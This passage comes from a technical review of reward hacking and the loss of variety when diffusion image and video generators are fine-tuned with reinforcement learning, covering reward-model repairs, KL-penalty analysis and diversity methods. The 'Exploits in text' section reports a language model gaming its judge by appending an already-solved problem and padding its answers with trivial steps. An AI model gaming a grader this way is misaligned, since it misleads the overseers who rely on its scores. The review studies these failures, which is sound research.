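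A comparison of four reward models, each taking its input from a different layer of the generator, also suggests that a reward model's initial quality matters, though four models are too few to establish a rule. The better a model's scores correlated with imaging quality, the longer motion lasted in training, from 290 updates before it largely disappeared to 850. Accuracy on held-out human preferences was a weaker predictor, since motion lasted longer with the least accurate model than with one that was 3 points more accurate.

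### Refitting the judge during training

If the trouble is a lack of supervision on new outputs, the obvious repair is to keep supplying it. In each round of CoRe, the head takes ten training steps. Each uses a newly generated video and two real ones, one good and one poor. Writing s for the head's raw score, the step reduces

log(1 + e^(s_generated − s_good)) + 0.5·log(1 + e^(s_poor − s_good))

Both terms shrink as the good real video pulls ahead of the others. Without the second term, the head could succeed by spotting trivial traces of generation, and its score would then indicate whether a video is real, with little bearing on whether it is any good. After the head's ten steps the generator takes one, to reduce

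max(0, s_good − s_generated)

This term reaches zero once the generated video scores as well as the good real one. Two other terms keep the generator's features close to those of the real video and continue the original training.

Refitting the head was not enough by itself. In one run without anchors to real videos, the share of videos with clear motion rose to 90% by update 300, then fell to 19% by update 750. The benchmark's consistency and smoothness scores rose as motion declined, because a nearly still video is automatically consistent and smooth.

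Su and colleagues trace this failure to the target they had set. The head scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, but the generator's loss had a target of 0.9, so it kept pushing the score up. When they replaced the fixed target with the score of the matching real video, the loss no longer did so on 44% of the generator's updates. Motion then held at 69%, compared with 57% under the fixed target. Much of the benefit therefore came from lowering the target, which is a different fix from giving the judge better data.

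The complete method raised the total score on VBench, a set of automatic video measures, from 83.96 to 84.92, and the total on its successor, VBench-2.0, from 56.3 to 58.0. However, subject consistency fell from 96.4 to 92.9, and imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, about the same level as after 1,000 updates with the fixed reward. The method takes only about two hours on four H100 processors, but it needs real videos with quality labels.

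It is unclear how much the generator improved overall, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the final run. The main results average 84.05 over six VBench measures, against 81.38 for the untrained generator. The appendix lists two versions of the same run that average 81.0 and 81.4, which is no improvement. The stability test is also short, because the results for the complete method come from step 600, earlier than the step at which the run described above had lost its motion.

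### Steep scores and invisible changes

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to fooling a classifier with adversarial examples. Tiny pixel changes can probably also raise a reward model's score greatly, and training that follows the gradient will move toward those changes. The argument also assumes that the score departs from human preference where the score is steep and agrees with it where the score is flat.

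To test that premise, Kim and Sim defined the sharpness of the reward r at an image x as the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ:

sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all changes ε smaller than ρ

One study trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with the gradient method DRaFT and tracked sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and at −0.67 with ImageReward, the two scorers used in place of human judgement. These correlations are consistent with sharpness harming image quality, but they don't show that it does, because all the measurements come from one training run and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate.

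Their repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the point at which training takes the gradient. Each update goes as follows:

1. Generate an image, score it, and compute how the score depends on the pixels and on the generator's weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and generate the image again.
3. Add the small pixel change that, according to step 1, lowers the score fastest.
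4. Compute the gradient of the score for this worsened image, and use it to update the original weights.

The effect of the pixel change is easy to work out. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, moving a distance ρ against it gives

r(x − ρ·g/‖g‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖g‖

so the generator pays a penalty proportional to the steepness of the score. Take ρ = 0.01 and two invented images. One scores 0.90 where the gradient has length 30, and the other scores 0.80 where it has length 5. Ordinary training favours the first. With the penalty their scores become 0.60 and 0.75, and training favours the second. The change to the weights applies the same idea to images that a slightly different generator would produce. Generating and differentiating the image a second time should roughly double the work per update.

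Kim and Sim added these steps to several gradient methods, including ReFL and another called AlignProp. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, again with HPSv2 as the training reward:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
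| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Plain AlignProp raised the preference score but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of hacking, and flattening reversed the drop. But plain AlignProp had gained only 1.4 points on the preference score, compared with 11 for ReFL. This looks more like poor training than successful exploitation of the reward, and flattening may have helped mainly by fixing the optimisation. ReFL trained well without flattening, which improved it only slightly. In a 17-person study of two larger generators, the flattened versions won between 57% and 65% of comparisons on visual quality. Kim and Sim regard that study as supporting evidence only.

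### Steepness without gradients

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT never compute the reward's gradient, and Kim and Sim leave such methods to future work. The adversarial argument probably applies to them only weakly. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so a random change to all of them typically moves the image only about 1/900 as far in the direction that raises the reward fastest as a deliberate change of the same size. A method that compares randomly varied images therefore gets only a faint signal about invisible pixel patterns. The argument still has some force, because GRPO magnifies faint signals when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and thousands of updates add up. But the exploits that GRPO found in the runs described earlier were easy to see, such as lettering that filled the picture and nearly identical faces.

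Large differences in score between equally good videos can distort GRPO's updates. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoliReward* that ordinary preference training only teaches a reward model to score good videos above bad ones, so it can still score one good video far above another because of an irrelevant feature. Suppose four videos in a group of eight are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 1 and the other seven videos 0. GRPO gives that one an advantage of 2.65, and its quirks dominate the update. If all four good videos had scored 1, each would have had an advantage of 1.

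Their remedy is to add pairs of good videos to the reward model's training data and penalise any difference between the two scores. The loss for such a pair is

−½·log σ(Δ) − ½·log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the difference and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability of preference. It is smallest when Δ = 0. Lian and colleagues then trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, using DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for images and video. The reward model with tied pairs was barely more accurate than the one without, at 78.3% against 77.6%. But the generator trained on it scored 0.900 on VBench-2.0's measure of how realistically a video shows people, against 0.869 with the ordinary reward model and 0.843 before training. Ties between bad videos didn't help, presumably because two videos can both be bad without being equally bad.

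This supports the general idea that exaggerated score differences are harmful, but not the adversarial version of the argument, because the differences here are between separate videos that anyone could tell apart.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A reward model can give high scores to bad outputs when it rewards a feature that usually accompanies quality and the generator can produce that feature without the quality. This can happen even if the scores vary smoothly and the outputs resemble the reward model's training data.

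Maze videos provide a clean test, because a maze has a correct answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, took Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a video generator that had already learned from demonstrations of maze-solving, and trained it further with Flow-GRPO. In one version the reward came from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they asked whether each video solved the maze. In the others, a tracking program followed the moving ball and compared its path with the correct one. For regular mazes the results were:

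| Reward | Exact solutions | Reached the goal | Correct steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Vision-language judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Exact-path rule | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Exact-path and partial-path rules | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training the generator on the judge's scores made it worse at solving mazes. The judge gave high scores to videos in which the ball moved smoothly and purposefully along a wrong path. It gave a perfect 1.0 to a video with visible glitches and wrote that there were none. Its score depended on whether a video looked like a solved maze, and a generator can produce that look without solving the maze.

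A generator can also earn a high path score by changing the maze in later frames, for instance by removing a wall. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term that compares the background of later frames with that of the first frame. This seems to have worked on most mazes, but in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the measure of how well the maze stayed intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0% during training, while exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. The paper doesn't explain this. Some of those solutions may depend on an altered puzzle, so the rule-based rewards may have been exploited. Rules of this kind also need a known answer, so they can't be used for open-ended prompts such as a request for a sunset.

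### Errors that begin with the annotators

For open-ended prompts, the reward has to come from people at some point, and people disagree. Lian and colleagues had five annotators label the same videos in two ways. The annotators agreed 55% of the time when picking the better of two videos, and 77% of the time when judging single videos as pass or fail on a stated criterion. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35 for the comparisons and 0.49 for the pass-or-fail judgments, so even the better method left a good deal of disagreement.

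Lian and colleagues built their reward model on pass-or-fail labels for 250,000 videos. Any video that passed counts as better than any that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. The labels cover specific defects, such as deformed bodies and impossible physics. That may matter more than the labels' higher agreement, because a reward model that wasn't trained to detect deformed hands is likely to miss them consistently. When they trained the generator on an existing motion-quality score instead, it kept producing deformities. They didn't train a matching reward model on pairwise labels, so the benefit of the cleaner labels alone is unknown.

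Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples can evidently miss something that matters during training. *SoliReward* reports that adding a second loss, which pushed scores towards pass or fail, barely changed a reward model's accuracy (78.3%, compared with 78.5% without it). But the loss shrank the average gap between the scores of good and bad videos by a fifth, and the video generator trained with that reward model improved much less in motion quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders for language models, cites a similar case in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models.

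### Exploits in text

Exploits are easier to understand in text than in video, because anyone can read what the model wrote. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems and used a second language model as the judge. The judge checks a solution step by step and ends with a verdict of yes or no. In early runs, the trained model learned to answer badly and then append a different problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward rose to its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

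The judge graded the appended solution instead of the answer to the assigned problem. That solution was correct and of a kind the judge handled well, so unfamiliar material is an unlikely cause of the error. A format rule fixed this by giving zero reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. With this rule, training with the best judge raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against the true ones.

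Other exploits came from how the reward was calculated. One formula based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps that the judge marked correct. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of four receives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 from this part of the reward. Splitting the easy parts into sixteen more trivial steps raises the fraction to 19 out of 20 and the reward to 0.38, without changing the mathematics. The model learned to write many trivial steps. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the majority of 16 attempts, without using a judge. That worked for about 150 training steps, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

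### Bad judges and bad rubrics

The exploits in *ScalePRM* come from a judge that makes mistakes and a formula that rewards the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes in medical and scientific question answering. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the main side effects". A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that are met.

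Verifier failure means the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. To detect it, *Checking the Checkers* had three stronger models apply the same rubric. The weak judge made recurring errors, such as giving full credit for half-met criteria and treating things the answer only implied as if they were stated. On the medical task, 39% of newly credited criteria were wrongly credited early in training and 65% later, so the model was increasingly learning what the judge would wrongly accept.

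With a strong judge, the error rate did not rise in this way. But when judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. This is the other kind of failure, in which the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric is inadequate. Most criteria are met by including something, so the trained model wrote answers that were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges that compared answers without a rubric are also language models and may have their own biases.

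*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by having a stronger judge regrade the answers on the same criteria and counting those the training judge overrated. This detects verifier failure but not an inadequate rubric, because both judges use the same rubric. It can also miss verifier failure when the stronger judge makes the same mistakes as the weaker one. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against judges that reason before grading learned to write text that the stronger gold judge also overrated.

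A flaw in the judge does no harm until the model being trained learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and observe how they affect training. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment of this type in which the model learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. A short run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound.

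### Combining several reward models

Adding more reward models might catch flaws that a single one misses, and this should work to the extent that their mistakes differ. Hong and colleagues combined a preference score with an object detector, which made training steadier, but the pictures stayed oversaturated.

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, to which Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object. They write the standard loss as

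C − (w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + …)

where the R's are rewards, the w's are weights and C is one target for all prompts. Prompts differ in how high a score a good image can reach, as they confirmed by sampling 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Once an image is as good as its prompt allows, they argue, a target above that level can only push the generator towards shortcuts.

Read literally, the objection isn't supported by the formula, because C is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. It makes more sense as an objection that a weighted sum has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing the score up however good the image already is. GRPO compares images only within a prompt, which removes differences between prompts, but it also keeps pushing when scores are near the ceiling, because it scales up whatever differences remain.

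A weighted sum of rewards also lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP's measure of agreement between image and prompt alone, that score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two human preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Their alternative uses the Pareto frontier, the set of images for which no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Before training, they generate many images for each prompt and record the scores of those on the frontier. During training, they use optimal transport to match the scores of worse images to points on the frontier with the lowest total distance, and train the generator to reduce that distance.

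The frontier alone doesn't exclude hacked images. A garish picture with the highest preference score is on it by definition, however badly it does on everything else. Recording the frontier before training protects against this, because the generator hasn't yet learned any exploits. It also gives each prompt an attainable target, much as the matching real video does in CoRe. Ba and colleagues also use a second version that updates the frontier during training, which relies on removing weak reward models first. They count CLIP as weak because it predicts human choices only 60% of the time, against 88% for their best scorer.

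People preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons. By the paper's stricter measure, 48% of images improved on both of two rewards and only 17% on all four, so most images still failed to improve on at least one reward.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) suggests that even a simple average can help if its parts are different enough. It trains Wan2.1-1.3B by passing back gradients from a frozen vision-language model, which answers questions about a video's match to the prompt, its physics and its visual quality. The target for each question is a yes-or-no answer with an explanation, and the loss is an average over all the words. These are the overall scores on VBench-2.0:

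| Questions used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 52.99 |
| Physics only | 51.81 |
| Match to prompt only | 52.15 |
| Visual quality only | 52.45 |
| Any two of these | 53.20 to 53.92 |
| All three | 55.38 |

Each type of question made results worse when used alone, but every combination of types improved them. Repeated runs with all three types varied by only about 0.3, so the gain from using all three is unlikely to be chance. In a blind study, people preferred the trained generator's videos in 29% of comparisons and the original generator's in 17%, with the rest tied.

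*Diffusion-DRF* used one judge for all the questions, so the benefit can't come from having several independent judges. The benefit also depended on showing the judge a real video of the same scene next to the generated one for the questions on physics and visual quality. When these real videos were removed or shuffled, the gain over the untrained generator was no larger than the variation between runs. The combination only delayed collapse, which still occurred when training continued beyond about 3,000 steps.

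## Staying close to the original model, and the loss of variety

Developers can protect against reward hacking by correcting the reward model or by adding a KL penalty, which leaves the scores unchanged but discourages the generator from moving away from the original model. They also rely on the penalty to keep outputs varied, but a short calculation suggests that it often can't, even if training works perfectly.

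### The best generator under a KL penalty

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces output x for some prompt, and p_ref(x) the probability under the original, or reference, model. With reward R(x), training maximises the average, over the generator's own outputs, of

R(x) − β·log( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

Researchers call this form of the penalty the reverse KL. To find the best p, define a new distribution

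p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp( R(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(x) = β·log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z. Put this in place of R(x) in the objective and p_ref cancels, leaving

β·log Z − β·KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical. The best generator is therefore p*, which multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward.

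For any two outputs a and b, Z drops out of the comparison:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

Suppose the original model draws the red bicycle at midday and at dusk equally often, and the reward model gives every midday picture 0.5 and every dusk picture 0.6. With β = 0.01, the exponent is 10, and the best generator draws the dusk scene about 22,000 times as often as the midday scene. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 1, and the best generator draws the dusk scene only about 2.7 times as often.

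Much smaller reward gaps also matter, including those that favor the worse picture. HPS scored the flawed picture of a bird above scissors 0.019 higher than the clean one. If the original model drew both kinds equally often, that error alone would make the flawed kind about seven times as common as the clean one at β = 0.01. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps before β is applied.

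When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their ratio stays the same as in the original model. If that model drew nine dusk scenes for every midday scene, and both earn the same reward, the trained model would still do so at any value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rarer output more common relative to an equally good one.

### Collapse as the correct answer

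In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula that the training objective itself leads to the loss of variety. Better optimisation or more computing power wouldn't help, because p* is concentrated on a few outputs. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one output about 10^43 times more likely than the other. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they say the objective causes collapse "by construction", whichever algorithm optimises it.

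The formula predicts the results of small experiments well. In one, a common answer scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1.0. The formula predicted that the trained model's preference would switch from the common answer to the rare one at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that the optimum is varied. In each batch it takes the outputs that score at least some threshold τ, and picks as an anchor z the one that the reference model finds most probable. Each output y above the threshold then receives the reward

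R(z) + β·( log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y) )

If we put this into the formula for p*, p_ref(y) cancels, so every output above the threshold becomes equally likely. In the nine-to-one bicycle example with β = 0.01, the adjustment is a bonus of only 0.022 for the rare scene.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a language model that had to answer 1 or 2, with the same reward for either. Under ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often. This result supports MARA. But with equal rewards, the theoretical optimum keeps the original model's proportions, so the theory doesn't explain the runs that dropped one answer entirely, let alone any that settled on the less common one. The training process must have contributed, probably because the answer a model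 samples more often also gets reinforced more often.

The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. In open-ended chat, MARA's answers scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the form of KL penalty, on a reward model not used in training, while GRPO's scored 1.32. MARA also averaged more distinct kinds of answer (4.14 or 4.62, against 3.96 for GRPO), but by one measure its answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's and less varied than the untrained model's. In one drug-design task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

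None of these tests involved images. MARA needs the reference model's probability for each output, which is not readily available from a diffusion model. It also relies on the reward being accurate above the threshold. If a reward model gives high scores to many kinds of garish picture that the reference model almost never produces, MARA will raise their rewards the most.

### Is the penalty or the reward to blame?

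With a KL penalty, every output the original model could produce keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which derives the same optimum, concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion appears to contradict the argument above, but an output can keep a probability above zero and still almost never appear. The midday bicycle has a probability of 1 in 22,000, so someone who looks at a hundred pictures will almost certainly not see it.

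*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, but argues that maximising average reward drives it and the KL penalty merely resists it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes receive more reward. At the optimum, outcomes then appear in proportion to their original rewards, which would give 55% dusk scenes and 45% midday ones. The penalty is no longer needed for variety and only keeps the model near the reference. One drawback is that mediocre outputs with middling scores also keep a good share.

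There is also a dispute about the form of the penalty. The forward KL takes its average over the reference model's outputs instead of the generator's, so it grows without limit if the generator stops producing something the reference model produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) considers the choice between such measures a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse in language models. GX-Chen and colleagues think the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more. They show that under a forward KL the optimum is

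p(x) = β·p_ref(x) / ( Λ − R(x) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the two equally common bicycle scenes, the formulas give quite different answers:

| β | Dusk to midday, reverse KL | Dusk to midday, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The forward KL doesn't prevent concentration, and it also leaves equal-reward outputs in their original proportions. But at the small values of β that developers use, it preserves much more variety than the reverse KL. The generator loses some variety if it draws the midday scene 5% of the time, as it does under the forward KL, but it loses practically all of it under the reverse KL, where the scene appears once in 22,000 pictures.

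These formulas describe the end point of training, which most runs never reach. They show where a run is heading, and a developer who stops early can keep more variety than the model would have at the end point.

### Good images that are all alike

Diversity collapse means that a generator's outputs become alike. Unlike noise collapse, which is visible in every image, it can't be seen in any single one, because each may still be sharp, attractive and faithful to its prompt. The two can occur in the same run, but a quality score can detect only noise collapse, and a reward model that scores one image at a time may even encourage diversity collapse. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) attributes the sameness that appears late in GRPO training partly to such rewards.

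*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term preference mode collapse for a generator that settles on a narrow look that its reward model scores highly, such as one glossy style or constant overexposure. The paper treats this as reward hacking that damages variety instead of quality, and introduces DivGenBench to measure it. The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. The prompts name specific attributes, and software such as a face recogniser and an object detector measures how much the resulting images differ.

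They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on HPSv2.1:

| Training | Range of styles | Spread of layouts | Variety of tones | Sameness of faces (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.348 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.391 |
| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.251 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest HPS score of the group but lost three quarters of the original range of styles. Part of that loss is a failure to follow instructions, because the prompts request different styles. When a prompt asks for a black-and-white photograph and the generator returns its usual glossy colours, the benchmark records less variety. The benchmark doesn't directly measure how much the images vary when the prompt stays the same.

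Chen and colleagues propose D²-Align, which alters the reward. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowers its HPS score. Instead of picking words by hand, they freeze the generator and learn one list of numbers that shifts how HPS represents every prompt, then train the generator on the shifted score. They argue that a KL penalty only weakens the effect of a biased reward and doesn't change its direction. The formula for p* supports this, because lowering β moves the generator from the original model towards the highest-scoring outputs, and a biased reward determines which outputs score highest.

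The comparison may overstate what the correction achieves. SRPO, an existing method that shares part of its training procedure with D²-Align, scored 0.234 for styles and 0.580 for layouts, close to D²-Align and above the untrained generator. But its HPS score ended below the untrained generator's, so it may have kept its variety by optimising the reward very little.

### Putting variety back

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause of the loss of variety, in addition to the optimum itself. The KL penalty acts only on images the generator still produces. Once midday bicycles stop appearing in the rollouts, no gradient remains to bring them back, so a small early shift can keep growing.

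The DRIFT method changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half of them, which tends to exclude extreme scores. It adds random noise to the network's representation of the prompt, mostly in the early steps that determine the composition. It also adds a bonus for each image that differs from the rest of its group, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity. A cap on the bonus keeps the generator from increasing it with broken pictures.

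These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as the reward. The Vendi score can be read as an effective number of distinct images, and the reward is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | PickScore, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

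The ordinary penalty recovered less than a tenth of the lost variety. DRIFT recovered about a third as measured by DreamSim, which it uses in training, and about a fifth as measured by the Vendi score, which is not part of its training. It also reached a much higher reward, though training optimised that same reward. The headline 81% gain in diversity comes from a coverage measure on which the untrained model scores 1.00, plain GRPO 0.07 and DRIFT 0.17.

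Liu, Li and colleagues present a theorem that the diversity bonus doesn't change which generator is optimal, but their own formula makes this doubtful. Summed over all the steps, the bonus equals the diversity of the finished image multiplied by a constant, so training optimises score plus diversity, which ranks images differently from score alone. This isn't a problem in practice, because if the bonus really left the optimum unchanged, the optimum would still be the collapsed generator.

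Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, try to repair a generator after it has collapsed. They describe collapse as suppression, not deletion: post-training makes most kinds of image improbable but doesn't erase the ability to draw them. They start with a generator that DiffusionNFT has trained to a high score and low variety, and proceed as follows:

1. Generate images with no prompt at all. These show what the generator now draws by default. Choose prompts whose text is least similar to them.
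2. For each chosen prompt, make two images from the same starting noise. The trained generator does two thirds of the steps for both. For one image, the frozen original model does the remaining steps. For the other, the trained generator does them without seeing the prompt.
3. Score both images with the original reward. Train the generator towards the higher-scoring image and away from the lower-scoring one.

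With a continuous reward such as PickScore, an extra rule ensures that the original model helped make at least half of the images the generator trains towards, even if a few of those images scored lower. After 50 training steps, the generator kept 98.9% of its PickScore reward and 99.0% of its GenEval reward, while DreamSim diversity rose by 58.8% and 55.0% respectively from the collapsed level.

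The quick recovery is good evidence that the loss is reversible. The evidence is weaker for Bao and colleagues' suggestion that the collapsed generator still contained everything needed to recover, because a frozen copy of the original model did a third of the steps for one image in each pair. A developer who hasn't kept the original weights couldn't use the method.

### Where the penalty is measured

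A KL penalty can also fail to protect image quality. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 using Flow-GRPO with β = 0.1, ten times the value they chose for their main comparison. The KL divergence was stable from the middle of training onwards, but videos from a later checkpoint had unrealistic noise textures.

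Their explanation is that the penalty compares the new generator's prediction with the original model's at each step, using half-finished samples from the new generator's rollouts. As those samples drift away from the original training data, the original model's predictions become unreliable, and agreeing with them no longer means that a video looks realistic. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large shift. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Flow-GRPO's random sampler can leave grain in its training samples, which might also produce noise textures.

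Their alternative, DDRL, measures the penalty on finished videos from a dataset, or on synthetic ones that the original model made in advance. Each update reduces

‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε‖² − A·log p_θ( x_t | x_{t+1} )

In the first term, x̃_t is a video from the dataset with noise ε mixed in, and the network predicts that noise, much as in its original training. The second term is the usual reward term, computed on the generator's own rollout with an advantage A. The first term is a forward KL, apart from a constant and the weighting of the noise levels. If the generator loses the ability to make a kind of video in the dataset, its prediction error on those videos rises, even if it no longer produces any. The first term therefore addresses the vanishing gradient that Liu, Li and colleagues describe. It also saves memory, because training no longer needs a copy of the original model.

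Ye and colleagues aim for the same optimum as under the reverse KL, but with the data distribution in place of p_ref. They prove that a forward KL gives this optimum if the rewards are first transformed by a particular exponential function. Their practical algorithm omits this function, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The omission may be fortunate, because the optimum in the theorem is as concentrated as the one GX-Chen and colleagues warn about, whereas an ordinary forward KL gives the less extreme ratios in the table above.

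To test DDRL, Ye and colleagues relied on human votes because a hacked generator also has high rewards. Voters saw two videos for the same prompt side by side in random order, and chose one or declared a tie without knowing which method had made which. Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes, covering two model sizes, two reward models and videos generated either from text or from a starting image. Each vote compared DDRL with DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO or the untrained generator. For the smaller model making videos from text, with the VideoAlign reward, the results were:

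| Training | VideoAlign reward | DDRL's lead in votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | 22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | |

The lead is the share of votes DDRL won minus the share it lost. It was positive in all 24 comparisons, though sometimes as small as 3 points. The votes average about 400 per comparison, so the smallest leads could easily be chance, but 24 results in the same direction are unlikely to be. A bigger concern is that about half the voters had co-written the paper. Hiding the labels helps only if they couldn't recognise their own method's output, and they could have told the two apart by DanceGRPO's distinctive oversaturated colours.

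In this table, the untrained generator did worse against DDRL than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO did, which suggests indirectly that those two methods had also improved the videos. These runs were stopped at 128 iterations to limit hacking. In a separate vote after 256 iterations, people preferred the untrained generator to DanceGRPO and to both versions of Flow-GRPO, but they preferred DDRL to the untrained generator by 32% to 16%, with the rest tied.

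DDRL also worked with synthetic data. On text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, and led Flow-GRPO by 22 points in votes. However, these runs were fairly short. Anchoring to data slows the damage from a bad reward but evidently doesn't always stop it. In the fixed-reward run by Su and colleagues, the videos lost most of their motion even though the generator kept training on real videos.

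### A fixed anchor or a moving one

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty to only about 10% of images, those whose scores look most suspicious. The penalty is useful only where the reward is wrong, because penalising an image that really is as good as its score just slows learning.

GARDO chooses which images to penalize by taking the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic rating. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text rendering but only 20% and 30% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and probably a penalty. The method also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a good image counts for less if it closely resembles another. It doesn't change negative advantages, so bad images aren't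 rewarded for being unusual.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of that run's drop in score on HPSv3, a scorer not used in training. The run with the ordinary penalty kept a higher HPSv3 score but scored 0.14 lower on GenEval. The diversity figure is weaker evidence because it seems to be computed from the same image features that GARDO uses to reward diversity. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested GARDO with PickScore as the reward, its DreamSim diversity was 0.444, higher than GRPO's 0.376 but far below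 the untrained model's 0.647.
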